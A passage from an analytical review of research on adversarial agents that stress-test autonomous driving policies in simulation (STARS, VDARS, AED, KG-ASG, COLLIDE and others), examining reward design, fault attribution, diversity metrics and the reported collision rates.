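The penalty is slightly larger than the reward so that the attacker never gains on average by changing lanes. A lane change that raises the chance of a crash from p to q adds 10·(q − p) to the attacker's expected reward, which is at most 10, and the penalty subtracts 10.5. Even a lane change that turned a certain miss into a certain crash would leave the attacker 0.5 worse off than doing nothing. With a penalty of 5, the attacker would still cut in whenever this raised the chance of a crash by more than 50 percentage points.

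Discounting strengthens the penalty's effect because the lane change comes before the crash. If the crash follows ten steps later and γ is 0.99, the crash reward is worth only 9.0 at the moment of the lane change, so the attacker has a net loss of 1.5. A second lane change subtracts another 10.5. Without discounting, however, the penalty exceeds the crash reward by only 0.5, and the distance reward could cancel that margin if an attacker gained enough by moving closer. Trained attackers also keep some randomness in their choices, so the reward makes aggressive acts rare but doesn't rule them out.

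### How the success rate changes with more attackers

Liu and colleagues tested four policies. Value iteration (VI) and robust value iteration (RVI) plan ahead in a simplified traffic model with a finite number of situations. D3QN is a neural network that estimates the future reward of each possible move and picks the move with the highest estimate. The fourth policy was trained with PPO, the same algorithm that trains the attackers. All four were trained to avoid collisions while driving fast. The highway had four lanes in one direction, and the vehicles nearest to the tested car became the attackers. In the merging scene, a side lane joined a two-lane main road.

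The table gives the attack success rates. For comparison, the last column gives the calculated probability that at least one of three independent attempts by a single attacker succeeds, 1 − (1 − p)³, where p is the success rate for one attacker.

| Tested policy and scene | 1 attacker | 2 attackers | 3 attackers | Three independent attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VI, highway | 47.88% | 76.08% | 72.75% | 86% |
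| RVI, highway | 47.06% | 74.55% | 85.49% | 85% |
| D3QN, highway | 13.64% | 27.75% | 58.24% | 36% |
| PPO, highway | 1.86% | 2.32% | 3.67% | 5% |
| VI, merging | 20.20% | 77.18% | 87.98% | 49% |
| RVI, merging | 32.30% | 81.41% | 90.33% | 69% |
| D3QN, merging | 6.84% | 13.03% | 30.99% | 19% |
| PPO, merging | 0% | 3.23% | 4.21% | 0% |

Liu and colleagues attribute the rise to cooperation, but some rise would occur without it because more attackers have more chances. Against D3QN on the highway, and against every policy in the merging scene, three attackers do much better than three independent attempts would. Against the other three policies on the highway, they do no better. This comparison is rough, because attackers in the same traffic are never independent, but it suggests that cooperation matters most for D3QN and for merging.

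Adding attackers does not always raise the rate. Against VI on the highway, a third attacker lowered it slightly. Against D3QN in a roundabout, it fell from 8.55% with one attacker to 7.31% with two, then rose to 20.75% with three.

VI and RVI are easy to defeat because their coarse model of traffic leads them into risky lane changes, and an attacker only has to drive close by in the next lane. PPO looks by far the most robust. Liu and colleagues write that a single attacker found no weakness in it, although their figures show this only for the merging scene. A low attack success rate can also mean that the attackers failed to learn, because they succeeded too rarely to have much to learn from. The study includes no run with ordinary traffic alone, so some of the crashes in VI's 47.88% might have happened without an attacker.

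### How attackers work together

Liu and colleagues describe two highway crashes that the same pair of trained attackers caused with D3QN, from different starting positions. In the first, which they call a siege, the tested car is in the outermost lane, with one attacker in front of it and the other beside it. The policy crashes while trying to overtake through the space between them. In the second, the tested car is following another vehicle in the outermost lane, and the attackers occupy the lane next to it, leaving it no lane to move into. The policy fails to slow down and hits the vehicle ahead.

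In both cases the attackers did nothing aggressive and the tested car could have braked and stayed in its lane, so blaming the policy seems right. One crash was a lane-change collision and the other a rear-end collision, but they may share a cause. D3QN seems to respond to slow traffic by changing lanes and to have no good alternative when the lane change is blocked.

The merging scene produced a more elaborate attack. One attacker keeps a suitable distance ahead of the tested car on the main road. Another, on the side lane, adjusts its speed and merges at the right moment, which prompts the tested car to change lane. If a vehicle is slightly behind in that lane, the tested car fails to predict the conflict and hits it. One attacker alone could hardly arrange this. (Liu and colleagues do not explain how the merge escapes the penalty on lane changes. Presumably joining from a side lane does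 not count as one.)

The timing depends on what the tested car does, so a scripted vehicle would struggle to reproduce the attack reliably. In *DYNNPC*, Lu, Tian and colleagues (2024) criticise many search-based testing methods for fixing the surrounding vehicles' behaviour before the run starts, which limits interactions that depend on the tested car or the traffic lights. Lu and colleagues instead generate the behaviour during the run, and likewise look for violations that the tested system causes.

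### VDARS and the search for novelty

STARS has no reward for variety. Liu and colleagues argue that it finds diverse failures because the reward does not specify an accident, and they support this with the examples above. They do not count accident types or measure distances between crashes.

In 2024, much the same team, with Ye Mu as first author, published a more developed version called VDARS. According to Qiu and colleagues, some of whom also worked on VDARS, it adds intrinsic rewards to promote novel failures. These are bonuses that depend on how new something is to the learner, added to the reward for causing a crash.

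*VCAT* (2024), a method for training attackers and then the car, calculates such a bonus with random network distillation. A network with fixed random weights turns each situation into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to predict that list. The prediction error is small for situations the second network has seen often and large for unfamiliar ones, so it serves as the bonus. If an attacker keeps repeating one manoeuvre, its bonus shrinks, which encourages it to try something else. But the bonus rewards unfamiliar traffic, which is only loosely related to new defects. The same failure to brake can receive a high bonus again if it happens at a new speed or in another lane.

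Qiu and colleagues sorted the VDARS crashes into collisions during left lane changes, collisions during right lane changes, and rear-end collisions. The highway results below are shares of all simulation runs.

| Tested policy and attackers | Left lane change | Right lane change | Rear-end |
|---|---|---|---|
| VI, 2 attackers | 34.24% | 39.56% | 2.28% |
| VI, 3 attackers | 44.38% | 26.92% | 1.45% |
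| D3QN, 2 attackers | 25.81% | 0% | 1.94% |
| D3QN, 3 attackers | 58.24% | 0% | 0% |

With two attackers, 93% of the D3QN crashes were left lane changes. Adding a third attacker doubled the success rate, but every crash was then a left lane change, so the attackers no longer found the one other failure they had found before. A tester looking only at the success rate would see an improvement and miss this loss. The VI crashes were more varied, probably because VI makes risky lane changes in both directions and the attackers did not have to choose between them. So the variety in a set of crashes partly depends on how many weaknesses the tested policy has.

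These figures cannot show what the novelty reward achieved. In eleven of the twelve combinations of scene, policy and number of attackers that Qiu and colleagues list, the three types add up to within 0.01 percentage points of the total that Liu and colleagues published for STARS in 2021. The exception is D3QN in the roundabout with three attackers, where the types add up to zero and the STARS total is 20.75%. Separate training runs would be very unlikely to match this closely, so the table probably contains the original STARS results sorted by type.

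### Traps without aggression

The hazard arbitration reward uses the attackers' behavior as evidence that the tested car is at fault. This can be wrong, because attackers can trap a car without any of them driving aggressively. Liu and colleagues call the policy's fault "obvious" in their three examples but describe no separate check of the other crashes.

Suppose the tested car is in the right-hand lane of a two-lane road with no hard shoulder. One attacker holds 20 m/s in front, another holds 25 m/s behind, and a third stays alongside with gentle changes of speed. If the gap between the front and rear attackers starts 30 m longer than the tested car, it shrinks by 5 m every second, so there will be a collision within 6 s whatever speed the tested car chooses. No attacker has changed lane or accelerated hard, so the reward as Liu and colleagues print it gives each of them 10.

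A simpler version needs only one attacker. The tested car slows down for a queue, and the attacker behind it does nothing and runs into it. This breaks the first rule of RSS, which is not to hit someone from behind. The attacker still earns the reward, which counts any collision of the tested car, and avoids the penalty, which covers only aggressive acts.

It is unclear how often STARS rewarded crashes like these, but they can't account for many of the D3QN failures on the highway. If a car is hit from behind while staying in its lane, the crash should count as a rear-end collision, and that category is almost empty. A car that moves into an occupied lane is usually at fault, so the breakdown of crashes by type supports the claim about responsibility better than the three examples do. The breakdown is less conclusive if an attacker in the next lane speeds up gently just as the tested car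 begins to cross.

Later systems deliberately trap the tested car. *Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles* presents ScenGE, which starts with one threatening vehicle and then adjusts the paths of others to reduce the tested car's room to manoeuvre and block its view. ScenGE produced 31.96% more severe collision cases on average than earlier methods. A car with less room and a worse view will crash more often however well it drives, so part of this increase may come from situations that no policy could have handled.

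### Failures that the limits hide

The ban on lane changes also causes the opposite error. In the earlier example, an attacker cuts in 20 m ahead of a car that needs only 12 m to avoid a collision. If the tested car hits it, the policy has a serious defect, but a STARS attacker would earn 10 for the crash and lose 10.5 for the lane change. Training therefore steers the attackers away from exposing the defect. A policy that reacts badly to every cut-in could pass the test, with the attackers' success rate near zero.

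The acceleration threshold has the same effect. Kuutti and colleagues' attacker exposed a flaw in the tested policy by braking at 6 m/s², the hardest it was allowed to brake. If the threshold in STARS is lower than that, the same attack would incur a penalty of 10.5 each time, and the attackers would learn to avoid it. Kuutti and colleagues limit the attacker to what a car can plausibly do, while Liu and colleagues limit it to what a considerate driver would do. The stricter limit makes a crash better evidence against the tested policy, but fewer of the policy's defects can then lead to a crash.

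Liu and colleagues make a related complaint about an earlier system by Wachi (2019), which rewarded several attackers for reaching their destinations as well as for causing crashes. They argue that the driving part of that reward was too restrictive and ruled out many failures for which the tested car was responsible. The same objection applies to their own ban. One remedy would be to test with several settings of the limits and report each result separately, so that the tests still reveal a policy that fails only against harder driving. Zhou's University of Waterloo master's thesis, *Aggressiveness-regulated Multi-agent Stress Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, treats the attackers' aggressiveness as something for the tester to regulate.

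### Knowing which attacker hit the car

With several attackers, an engineer also needs to know which one caused the crash. *KG-ASG* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) assigns one primary attacker to cause the collision. Up to two support vehicles restrict the tested car's escape routes or affect its timing, but must not touch it.

The system begins with nine-second scenes from Waymo's recorded traffic data, rebuilt in a simulator. A small language model, fine-tuned on 1,500 examples of crash reasoning, chooses a type of collision that suits the scene, such as rear-end, crossing, cut-in or merging, and assigns the roles. A separate program proposes 32 paths for each attacker, and the system selects one that fits its role. It then applies filters for road boundaries, traffic signals, physical limits and the rule that only the primary attacker may hit the tested car.

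Wang and colleagues compared the full system with a version that had the same number of vehicles but no language model to assign roles. The simpler version caused a collision in 93.00% of scenes and the full system in 92.60%, but 43.60% of the simpler version's scenes involved multiple collisions, compared with none of the full system's.

An intermediate version with the language model and the roles, but without the strict filters, caused collisions in 92.80% of scenes. Only 68.80% met the full standard, which requires the primary attacker to cause the collision with no other collision and no road or signal violation. With the full system, 92.20% met it. The strict filters probably account for most of the increase, since they reject any scene with a second collider.

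Wang and colleagues call this attribution. It identifies which attacker hit the tested car, but not whether the tested car drove badly. A support vehicle that obeys every rule but blocks the escape route makes the crash harder for the tested car to avoid, even though it also makes the crash easier to explain. The primary attacker typically brakes hard, merges late, crosses aggressively or fails to yield, and some of these behaviours would put it at fault under most rules of the road. KG-ASG therefore produces the cut-ins and merges that STARS discourages, but without any claim that the tested car is responsible for the resulting crashes.

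Its results also show that vehicles can obey traffic rules without driving moderately. With only the traffic-rule filters switched on, no scene contained a signal violation, but 89.80% exceeded the limits on acceleration. Adding the physical filters reduced this share to 13.00%, though 19.40% of scenes still exceeded the limits on sideways acceleration.

The 92.60% success rate comes from tests in which the tested car replays its recorded path and cannot react. It therefore measures how well the system can place an attacker in the way of a known path. Against three controllers that could respond, the rates were between 39.00% and 47.40%. Wang and colleagues then allowed up to five retries, in which the system studies how the tested car escaped and changes the attack to match:

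| Controller in the tested car | Success before retries | Success with up to five retries |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligent Driver Model | 47.40% | 55.40% |
| Cruise | 44.60% | 51.80% |
| Expert | 39.00% | 53.00% |

If the tested car escaped by braking early, the next attempt delays the danger so that less braking distance remains. If it escaped by steering, the next attempt blocks the side more firmly. Each retry removes the manoeuvre that worked, which is a problem for a tester looking for the car's own mistakes. The controller may have done exactly what a careful driver would do, and the retry changes the scene so that this is no longer enough. Some of the added crashes may expose real weaknesses, such as a controller that can escape in only one way, but others may be unavoidable. Identifying the primary attacker does not help distinguish between them.

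## AED: rewards written by a language model for each accident type

STARS rewards its attackers equally for every kind of crash, so they can end up causing only one kind, as three attackers did against D3QN on the highway. To avoid this, Qiu and colleagues designed AED to train separate attackers for each accident type. Each type needs its own reward, which they had a language model write.

### Rewards as computer code

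Writing a reward by hand usually takes many attempts. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey in which 92% of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners said they design rewards by trial and error, and 89% said the results were sub-optimal. Eureka instead gives the language model GPT-4 the simulator's source code and a short description of a task, such as spinning a pen in a robot hand, and GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions in Python. The system trains a robot with each one, measures how well each robot does the task, and gives GPT-4 the best reward with a record of how its components changed during training. GPT-4 then writes 16 new versions. Eureka does five rounds in each of five independent runs, trying up to 400 rewards per task. Its rewards beat those of human experts on 83% of 29 simulated robot tasks.

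Eureka needs an automatic score for the finished behaviour, which is easy to compute for many robot tasks. Testing driving policies this way would need a program that recognises crashes that are the tested car's fault. Such a program would already contain a fault rule, which is the hardest part of the reward to write.

*ICPL* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2024) replaces the automatic score with a person's judgment. In each round, the language model writes six rewards and the system trains an agent with each. The person watches a video of each agent and picks the best and the worst, and the model uses these choices to write the next six rewards. Picking the best of six takes five comparisons and picking the worst of the remaining five takes four, so five rounds take 45. Choosing the overall winner adds four, for a total of 49. In tests where a task score stood in for the person, ICPL matched or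 beat earlier preference-based methods with less than a thirtieth as many comparisons.

AED also has a person choose among six candidate rewards. But Qiu and colleagues' worked example has only one round, while Eureka and ICPL both rely on several rounds of improvement.

### From an accident type to a group of attackers

In that example, the aim is to make D3QN crash while changing lane to the left, with three attackers on the highway. The process has four steps before any filtering:

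1. The researchers give the language model (GPT-4o) a description of the simulator, the name of the accident type, an account of how such a crash happens, and criteria for deciding when the tested policy is at fault.
2. The model writes six reward functions.
3. Each reward trains its own group of attackers with MAPPO, the algorithm that STARS uses. Training lasts 10 million simulator steps.
4. A person watches videos of each group against the tested policy, and keeps the reward that led to the highest share of effective left-lane-change collisions.

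The winning reward first checks that the tested car was changing lanes to the left just before the collision. It also checks whether the tested policy caused the crash, and it limits how sharply the attackers may steer and accelerate. These limits resemble the penalty for aggression in STARS and have the same drawbacks.

AED repeats the process for each accident type. If every candidate gets the full 10 million steps, three accident types take 18 training runs and 180 million steps in total, whereas one hand-written reward takes a single run.

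The language model is also meant to generate the accident types, but the experiments use only left-lane-change, right-lane-change and rear-end collisions. Engineers would list these for a highway anyway, so the experiments cannot show whether a language model would find a type of failure that engineers had missed.

### Learning to prefer effective crashes

The chosen reward worked poorly at first. After training, 36.67% of the collected runs were effective left-lane-change crashes, 1.00% were rear-end collisions, and 62.33% were ineffective accidents. Qiu and colleagues therefore trained another model to score effective crashes of the intended type above everything else.

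A preference model learns from pairs of runs, each with a label for the better one. The usual formula, known as the Bradley–Terry model, turns the scores of two runs into a probability:

P(A is better than B) = e^S(A) / (e^S(A) + e^S(B)),

where S(A) is the model's total score for run A. Suppose A is an effective left-lane-change crash with a score of 1, and B is a crash in which an attacker hit the tested car, with a score of 2. The model then gives A only a 27% chance of being the better run. The label says that A is better, so the model incurs a penalty of −ln 0.27 = 1.3. If training raises A's score to 3 and lowers B's to 0, the probability rises to 95% and the penalty falls to 0.05.

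The attackers then train on the language model's reward together with the preference model's score. Suppose the reward is 10 for any crash that passes its checks, including some in which the tested car did nothing wrong. If the attackers can cause one of these useless crashes in 90% of attempts and an effective crash in 50%, the expected reward per attempt is 9 for the useless crash and 5 for the effective one. If the preference model subtracts 3 from the useless crash and adds 3 to the effective one, the expected rewards become 6.3 and 6.5, so the attackers do better by causing effective crashes. With a correction of only 2, the useless crash would still have the higher expected reward, so the result depends on how heavily the preference score is weighted.

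After this second stage, effective left-lane-change crashes rose to 88.89%. Qiu and colleagues give the starting figure as 36.67% in their account of the example but 32.22% in their table of results. The first may be a share of crashes and the second a share of all runs, since the three shares in the account add up to 100% without including runs that had no crash. Both figures would be correct if 88% of the runs ended in a crash. The gain is more than 50 percentage points with either figure.

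### Who decides which crash is better

The three shares match exactly 300 runs, sorted into groups of 110, 3 and 187. After the sorting, nobody needs to compare pairs by hand, because each of the 110 effective crashes ranks above each of the other 190 runs, which gives 20,900 labelled pairs. Whoever sorts the runs therefore decides fault at that stage.

A person could sort 300 runs in a day or two, but the final tests are much larger. All but one of the percentages for AED and its unfiltered version are consistent with 180 runs per result, which would make almost 13,000 runs across the 72 results. That is a lot for people to judge by eye, so a program probably applied the fault criteria. The same program could have sorted the training runs.

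If a program did both jobs, the filter adds no new judgement about fault. It trains the attackers to satisfy the program's rule more often, and the tests then measure success by the same rule. Corso and colleagues' experiment with RSS had the same limitation. If people sorted the training runs, the filter could correct mistakes in the language model's code, but AED would need considerably more human work than choosing among six rewards.

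### Results on the highway and the roundabout

Qiu and colleagues tested VI, RVI and D3QN on the highway and in a roundabout, with two or three attackers. They compared AED with VDARS, which uses one hand-written reward, and with Parallel Eureka, which is AED without the preference filter. (The name is slightly misleading, because in AED a person chooses the reward and in Eureka an automatic score does.)

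Each entry below gives the percentage of runs that ended in an effective crash of the named type, in the order VDARS / Parallel Eureka / AED.

| Scene, tested policy, attackers | Left lane change | Right lane change | Rear-end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, VI, 2 | 34.24 / 97.22 / 100 | 39.56 / 90.00 / 95.00 | 2.28 / 53.33 / 60.56 |
| Highway, RVI, 2 | 61.88 / 100 / 100 | 11.18 / 83.89 / 87.77 | 1.49 / 58.33 / 63.89 |
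| Highway, D3QN, 2 | 25.81 / 73.89 / 90.00 | 0 / 90.56 / 100 | 1.94 / 13.89 / 31.11 |
| Highway, VI, 3 | 44.38 / 97.22 / 100 | 26.92 / 92.78 / 90.00 | 1.45 / 90.56 / 95.60 |
| Highway, RVI, 3 | 79.51 / 97.78 / 100 | 5.13 / 75.56 / 90.56 | 0.85 / 47.22 / 82.22 |
| Highway, D3QN, 3 | 58.24 / 32.22 / 88.89 | 0 / 11.11 / 12.22 | 0 / 36.11 / 55.00 |
| Roundabout, VI, 2 | 2.57 / 7.22 / 6.67 | 11.07 / 12.78 / 10.56 | 6.13 / 3.33 / 6.67 |
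| Roundabout, RVI, 2 | 1.67 / 5.00 / 8.33 | 12.23 / 8.33 / 10.56 | 13.90 / 2.78 / 3.33 |
| Roundabout, D3QN, 2 | 0.58 / 8.89 / 8.89 | 1.46 / 2.22 / 3.89 | 5.26 / 15.56 / 21.67 |
| Roundabout, VI, 3 | 1.54 / 1.11 / 3.33 | 13.31 / 17.22 / 24.44 | 10.74 / 5.56 / 17.78 |
| Roundabout, RVI, 3 | 2.70 / 1.11 / 4.44 | 17.01 / 11.11 / 16.11 | 7.29 / 7.78 / 11.67 |
| Roundabout, D3QN, 3 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 5.00 / 8.33 | 0 / 5.56 / 5.00 |

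AED has the highest rate in 26 of the 36 comparisons and ties for the highest in three. Parallel Eureka is ahead in four and VDARS in three, and six of those seven are in the roundabout.

The best evidence for AED comes from D3QN on the highway with two attackers. AED made D3QN crash during a right lane change in every run, while VDARS never did, so a tester using only VDARS could have concluded that D3QN changes lanes to the right safely. On the same road, VDARS caused rear-end collisions in at most 2.28% of runs, while AED caused them in 31.11% to 95.60%.

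Adding a third attacker, however, cut AED's rate for D3QN's right lane changes from 100% to 12.22%. D3QN is no safer when there are more attackers, so either the attackers interfered with each other or the language model wrote a worse reward for three of them. A tester who had run only the three-attacker test would have badly underestimated this weakness.

The preference filter helps most where the first reward was mediocre. Averaged over the 18 highway results, it raises the rate from 69% to 80%. This is the fairest comparison in the study, because both versions target the same accident types and start from rewards written in the same way. But the filter also adds a second stage of training, which may account for some of the gain.

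Small differences in the table mean little. With 180 runs, one extra crash changes a rate by 0.56 points, so Parallel Eureka's lead over AED for left lane changes in the roundabout (VI, two attackers) may be only 13 crashes against 12. Qiu and colleagues also print a small number beside each rate that looks like a standard deviation across training runs, but some of these numbers cannot be. For three training runs that average 92.78%, the standard deviation can be at most about 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the printed number is 0.48. If 0.48 is in percentage points, it is smaller than chance alone would normally produce. The published spreads therefore give little idea of how much the results would change with new training runs.

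### Why the roundabout is harder

AED's highest rate in the roundabout is 24.44%, and its average is under 10%. VDARS made RVI crash there in more than a quarter of runs, so the tested policies are not especially safe in the roundabout. With two attackers, VDARS caused rear-end collisions with RVI in 13.90% of runs. AED's attackers caused them in 3.33%, even though they had trained specifically to do so.

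The choice of accident types may be part of the problem. In the roundabout that Liu and colleagues built for STARS, the tested car starts on one of four approach roads and the attackers start on the ring. The obvious mistake for the tested car is to enter the ring without giving way, but none of the three types describes this. A crash at the entrance has to be classified under a type designed for parallel lanes, and a reward that first checks for a lane change may never detect it.

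Failures are also rarer in the roundabout, which slows learning. If early attempts almost never cause an effective crash, the attackers have few successes to learn from, and the preference model has few good examples to compare with bad ones.

AED's tests leave out the merging scene and the PPO-trained policy used in the STARS study. STARS had the most trouble making that policy crash, so testing AED on it would have been the most informative check of the claim that AED finds hidden weaknesses.

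### Three specialists against one generalist

VDARS trains its attackers to cause any crash, and Qiu and colleagues then divide its crashes by type. For VI on the highway with two attackers, the VDARS rates add up to 34.24 + 39.56 + 2.28 = 76.08%, exactly the overall success rate that Liu and colleagues reported for STARS. Those attackers could not have reached 100% for left lane changes without giving up their right-lane-change and rear-end crashes. Comparing AED's 100% with VDARS's 34.24% therefore compares attackers trained to cause one type of crash with attackers trained to cause any type, while counting only one type of the latter's crashes.

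A fairer comparison gives both systems the same number of test runs. If a tester divides AED's runs equally among its three groups of attackers, its overall effective-crash rate is the average of the three groups' rates. The next table compares this average with the VDARS total.

| Scene and tested policy | VDARS, 2 attackers | AED, 2 attackers | VDARS, 3 attackers | AED, 3 attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
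| Highway, VI | 76.1% | 85.2% | 72.8% | 95.2% |
| Highway, RVI | 74.6% | 83.9% | 85.5% | 90.9% |
| Highway, D3QN | 27.8% | 73.7% | 58.2% | 52.0% |
| Roundabout, VI | 19.8% | 8.0% | 25.6% | 15.2% |
| Roundabout, RVI | 27.8% | 7.4% | 27.0% | 10.7% |
| Roundabout, D3QN | 7.3% | 11.5% | 0% | 4.4% |

On the highway, AED still leads in five of six cases, but usually by much less than the separate rates suggest. In the roundabout, VDARS finds about two to four times as many failures in VI and RVI. The 0% for D3QN with three attackers is doubtful, because STARS reported 20.75% for that case.

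The table's comparison of the two systems may be slightly unfair. AED's attackers sometimes cause effective crashes of a type they were not aiming for, and the average leaves these out. VDARS may benefit from a looser fault rule, since its three types account for every successful attack and none are set aside as ineffective. A stricter check might have removed some of these crashes.

If AED's runs were divided equally among the accident types, then for VI with two attackers on the highway, it would produce effective left-lane-change crashes in 33% of all runs, right-lane-change crashes in 32% and rear-end crashes in 20%, compared with 34%, 40% and 2% for VDARS. AED would find slightly fewer lane-change crashes but about nine times as many rear-end crashes, so a tester who wants examples of every type would prefer it.

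None of this shows that the language model caused the improvement, because AED differs from VDARS both in using a language model to write the rewards and in having a separate reward for each accident type. Researchers could separate these effects by writing three specialised rewards by hand. For left lane changes, they could keep the hazard arbitration reward but give the 10 points only if the tested car was moving left when it crashed. If attackers trained with these rewards did as well as AED's, the benefit would come from specialisation, and the language model would only save some programming.

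### A diversity score with a maximum of three

Qiu and colleagues measure diversity over three rounds of training. In the first round, the most common type of effective failure scores 1. In the second, they ignore that type, find the most common of the others, and add its share of all effective failures in that round. The third round works the same way with whatever type remains, so the score cannot exceed 3.

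AED trains with a different reward in each round, one for each accident type. If each group of attackers causes only the crash it was trained to cause, AED scores 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. VDARS uses the same reward in all three rounds. If its mix of crashes also stays the same, it scores 2 − p, where p is the share of crashes that belong to the most common type. For VI on the highway with two attackers, 52% of crashes are right-lane-change crashes, so VDARS would score 1.48.

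This penalises variety within a single group of attackers. The best possible generalist group, which causes all three accident types equally often in every round, scores only 1 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 1.67, while three groups that can each cause only one type score 3.

In Qiu and colleagues' table, VDARS causes crashes of all three types in nine of the twelve combinations of scene, policy and number of attackers, though some types are rare. They nevertheless conclude that it typically finds only one or two. They also report that AED scores 3 or close to it in every combination, which is hard to reconcile with its 0% for left-lane-change crashes with D3QN in the roundabout with three attackers. AED's score there can't exceed 2 unless attackers trained for the other two types caused some left-lane-change crashes by accident.

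The score also depends only on each type's share of the failures, so it doesn't reflect how many there are. Attackers that succeed in 3.33% of runs, or perhaps 6 out of 180, can add a full point, just like attackers that succeed every time. The score does show that AED can direct attackers towards a type the tester names, at least on the highway, but it is little evidence of whether AED would explore more widely than VDARS if the tester named no type.

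### The work left for people

In AED, a language model programs the rewards, but people still make several of the decisions that determine what counts as a useful crash. Qiu and colleagues nevertheless write that the model designs rewards without human experts.

Someone has to give the language model criteria for when the tested policy is at fault. If the criteria don't mention avoidability, for example, the reward code probably won't check for it. A person then has to choose among six rewards for each accident type, which takes five comparisons per type, or 15 for three types. Each comparison is laborious because the person has to estimate what share of the crashes in each set of videos is effective. With 20 crashes per reward, choosing three rewards would take 360 decisions about fault.

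Liu and colleagues had fewer decisions to make for STARS. They chose a handful of reward settings and used the same design in all three scenes. AED makes it easier to add a new accident type, because a tester can describe it in words instead of writing code to detect it. A better language model would probably write fewer faulty rewards than GPT-4o did. But it could not settle whether a car should share the blame for a crash that another driver started, because that is a decision about what drivers owe one another.

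### Generating a requested crash directly

AED takes millions of simulator steps to learn to cause one accident type. *Controllable Collision Scenario Generation via Collision Pattern Prediction* (Chen, Kung and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that lets a user choose the type of crash and the time until impact, then generates a matching path for the attacker in under half a millisecond.

They first built a collection of 8,586 artificial collisions called COLLIDE, starting from ordinary recorded traffic. They chose a moment in a recording, worked out where another vehicle would have to be to hit the recorded car at that moment, and drew a smooth path that took the vehicle there. They discarded paths that left the road or hit someone else. The impacts come between 4.5 and 9 seconds after the start, and the collisions cover five types based on American crash statistics. The angle between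 the two cars at impact largely determines the type:

| Accident type | Angle between the cars at impact |
|---|---|
| Rear-end | About 0° |
| Lane change | About 20° |
| Crossing at a junction | About 90° |
| Left turn across the other car's path | About 90°, after approaching from opposite directions |
| Opposite direction | About 180° |

A neural network trained on this collection predicts where the tested car will be at the requested time, then chooses the attacker and predicts its position and heading relative to the tested car at impact. A fifth-degree polynomial curve joins the attacker's current position to the point of impact. Setting the impact before the path keeps small errors from building up and making the attacker miss.

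The generated path caused a collision in 81% of cases, and 81% of those collisions had the right angle for the requested type. Multiplying the two rates for each type and averaging the results suggests that about 65% of requests produce the requested type of crash. The lowest figure is 45%, for lane changes. The same calculation gives about 16% for the best comparison method, C-STRIVE, which is adapted from an earlier generator. The angle alone can't distinguish a junction crossing from a left turn, so some collisions counted as one of those types may be the other.

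The 81% collision rate applies to a car that follows its recorded path. When Chen and colleagues put a working planner in the tested car, the average collision rate was 29% for the Intelligent Driver Model, 30% for a simple rule-based planner and 39% for PDM, a stronger planner from a 2023 competition. C-STRIVE's rates against the same planners were 21%, 25% and 24%. These figures are below 81% mostly because the planners react. COLLIDE's attacker learns from recorded traffic and never trains against a particular planner, so it can't learn how that planner behaves, as AED's attackers can.

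Unlike AED, COLLIDE has no fault rule. In its rear-end crashes, the attacker has to reach a point behind the tested car and hit it, which breaks the first rule of RSS. In an effective rear-end crash in AED, the tested car should instead run into the vehicle ahead. Both systems would report a rear-end collision, but only AED's would count against the tested policy. A high rate for an accident type is therefore evidence about the policy only if the tester also reports which car hit the other.

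Chen and colleagues also used the crashes to tune PDM's settings, which lowered its collision rate, averaged over the five accident types, from 33.4% to 30.5%. Tuning on C-STRIVE's crashes lowered it to 30.4%, so better control over accident types brought no overall advantage here. After tuning, PDM still crashed in 70.4% of rear-end scenes. Chen and colleagues note that a car can escape some rear-end and opposite-direction crashes only by steering aside, so many of these crashes may be very hard to avoid.

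### Language models that write the scenario

*LD-Scene* (2025) also uses a language model to specify the crash. The user describes an event in ordinary language, such as a cut-in or emergency braking, and the language model turns the request into a loss function, a formula whose value is lower the closer a set of vehicle paths comes to that event. The formula steers a diffusion model, which creates the paths by gradually removing noise from random ones. The language model also sets weights that control how aggressive the attacker is, and an automatic debugging step repairs faulty code. As in AED, the user can ask for an accident type without programming it, but the formula guides the creation of paths instead of training an attacker by trial and error.

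*Teach-to-Crash* (Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim, 2026) uses a language model to write the attackers' movements directly, without a reward or loss function. The movements are a list of target speeds and positions on a grid around the tested car. The model produces ten scenarios at a time and receives the results. When the collision rate stops improving, a second language model with stronger reasoning generates a new strategy. On a highway map in the CARLA driving simulator, 90.79% of the scenarios ended in a collision, compared with 79.09% for PAFOT, an earlier method that searches the same kind of grid with a genetic algorithm.

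Teach-to-Crash measures diversity by comparing scripts. If two scripts have four entries each and share three, they contain five different entries in total, so the distance between them is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4. The average distance between Teach-to-Crash's scenarios was 0.547, and each search produced about 404 distinct clusters of failures. AED's score could not exceed 3, so the two counts are not comparable. Many different scripts can also lead to the same mistake by the tested car, just as very different attacks exploited the same flaw in Kuutti and colleagues' experiment.

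Ghazal and colleagues use a rough test of whether the collision was avoidable instead of a fault rule. A collision counts as avoidable if, at any moment in the last two seconds before impact, the tested car had at least 5 m of free space to the side or more clear road ahead than it needed to stop. The stopping distance is v²/(2 × 6.5) + 1.5 metres, which is about 32 m at 20 m/s. With CARLA's built-in driver, 39.80% of collisions were avoidable by this test in one set-up and 80.27% in another with a different rule for the tested car's speed.

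Ghazal and colleagues chose these thresholds themselves and call the result weak evidence that a scenario exposes a flaw the car's developers could correct. The test can also misclassify crashes. If another vehicle hits the tested car from behind on an otherwise empty road, the collision counts as avoidable because there is plenty of clear road ahead, even though braking would have made it worse.

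## Could the crash have been avoided? Replays and feasibility limits

The free-space test in Teach-to-Crash gives very different results for different drivers. When Ghazal and colleagues replaced CARLA's built-in driver with a learned one in their first set-up, the share of avoidable collisions more than doubled, to 84.06%. A more direct check is to put another driver in the tested car and see whether it escapes. Researchers can do this after a crash by re-running its last seconds. They can also estimate in advance where an escape is still possible, and keep the attackers from blocking it.

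### Replaying the last two seconds

*Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis* (Nishiyama, Ynocente Castro and colleagues, 2020) uses counterfactual replay, which rewinds each crash by two seconds and resumes the simulation with a different driver in the tested car. The other vehicles' policies run again too, so those vehicles respond to the new driver instead of repeating their recorded movements. The simulator is deterministic, so any change in the outcome comes from the change of driver.

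The tested policy is a version of the Intelligent Driver Model that controls speed but not steering. It monitors a fan-shaped area extending 20 m ahead and slows for the nearest vehicle inside it. The settings that matter here are the fan's widest and narrowest angles and a braking parameter.

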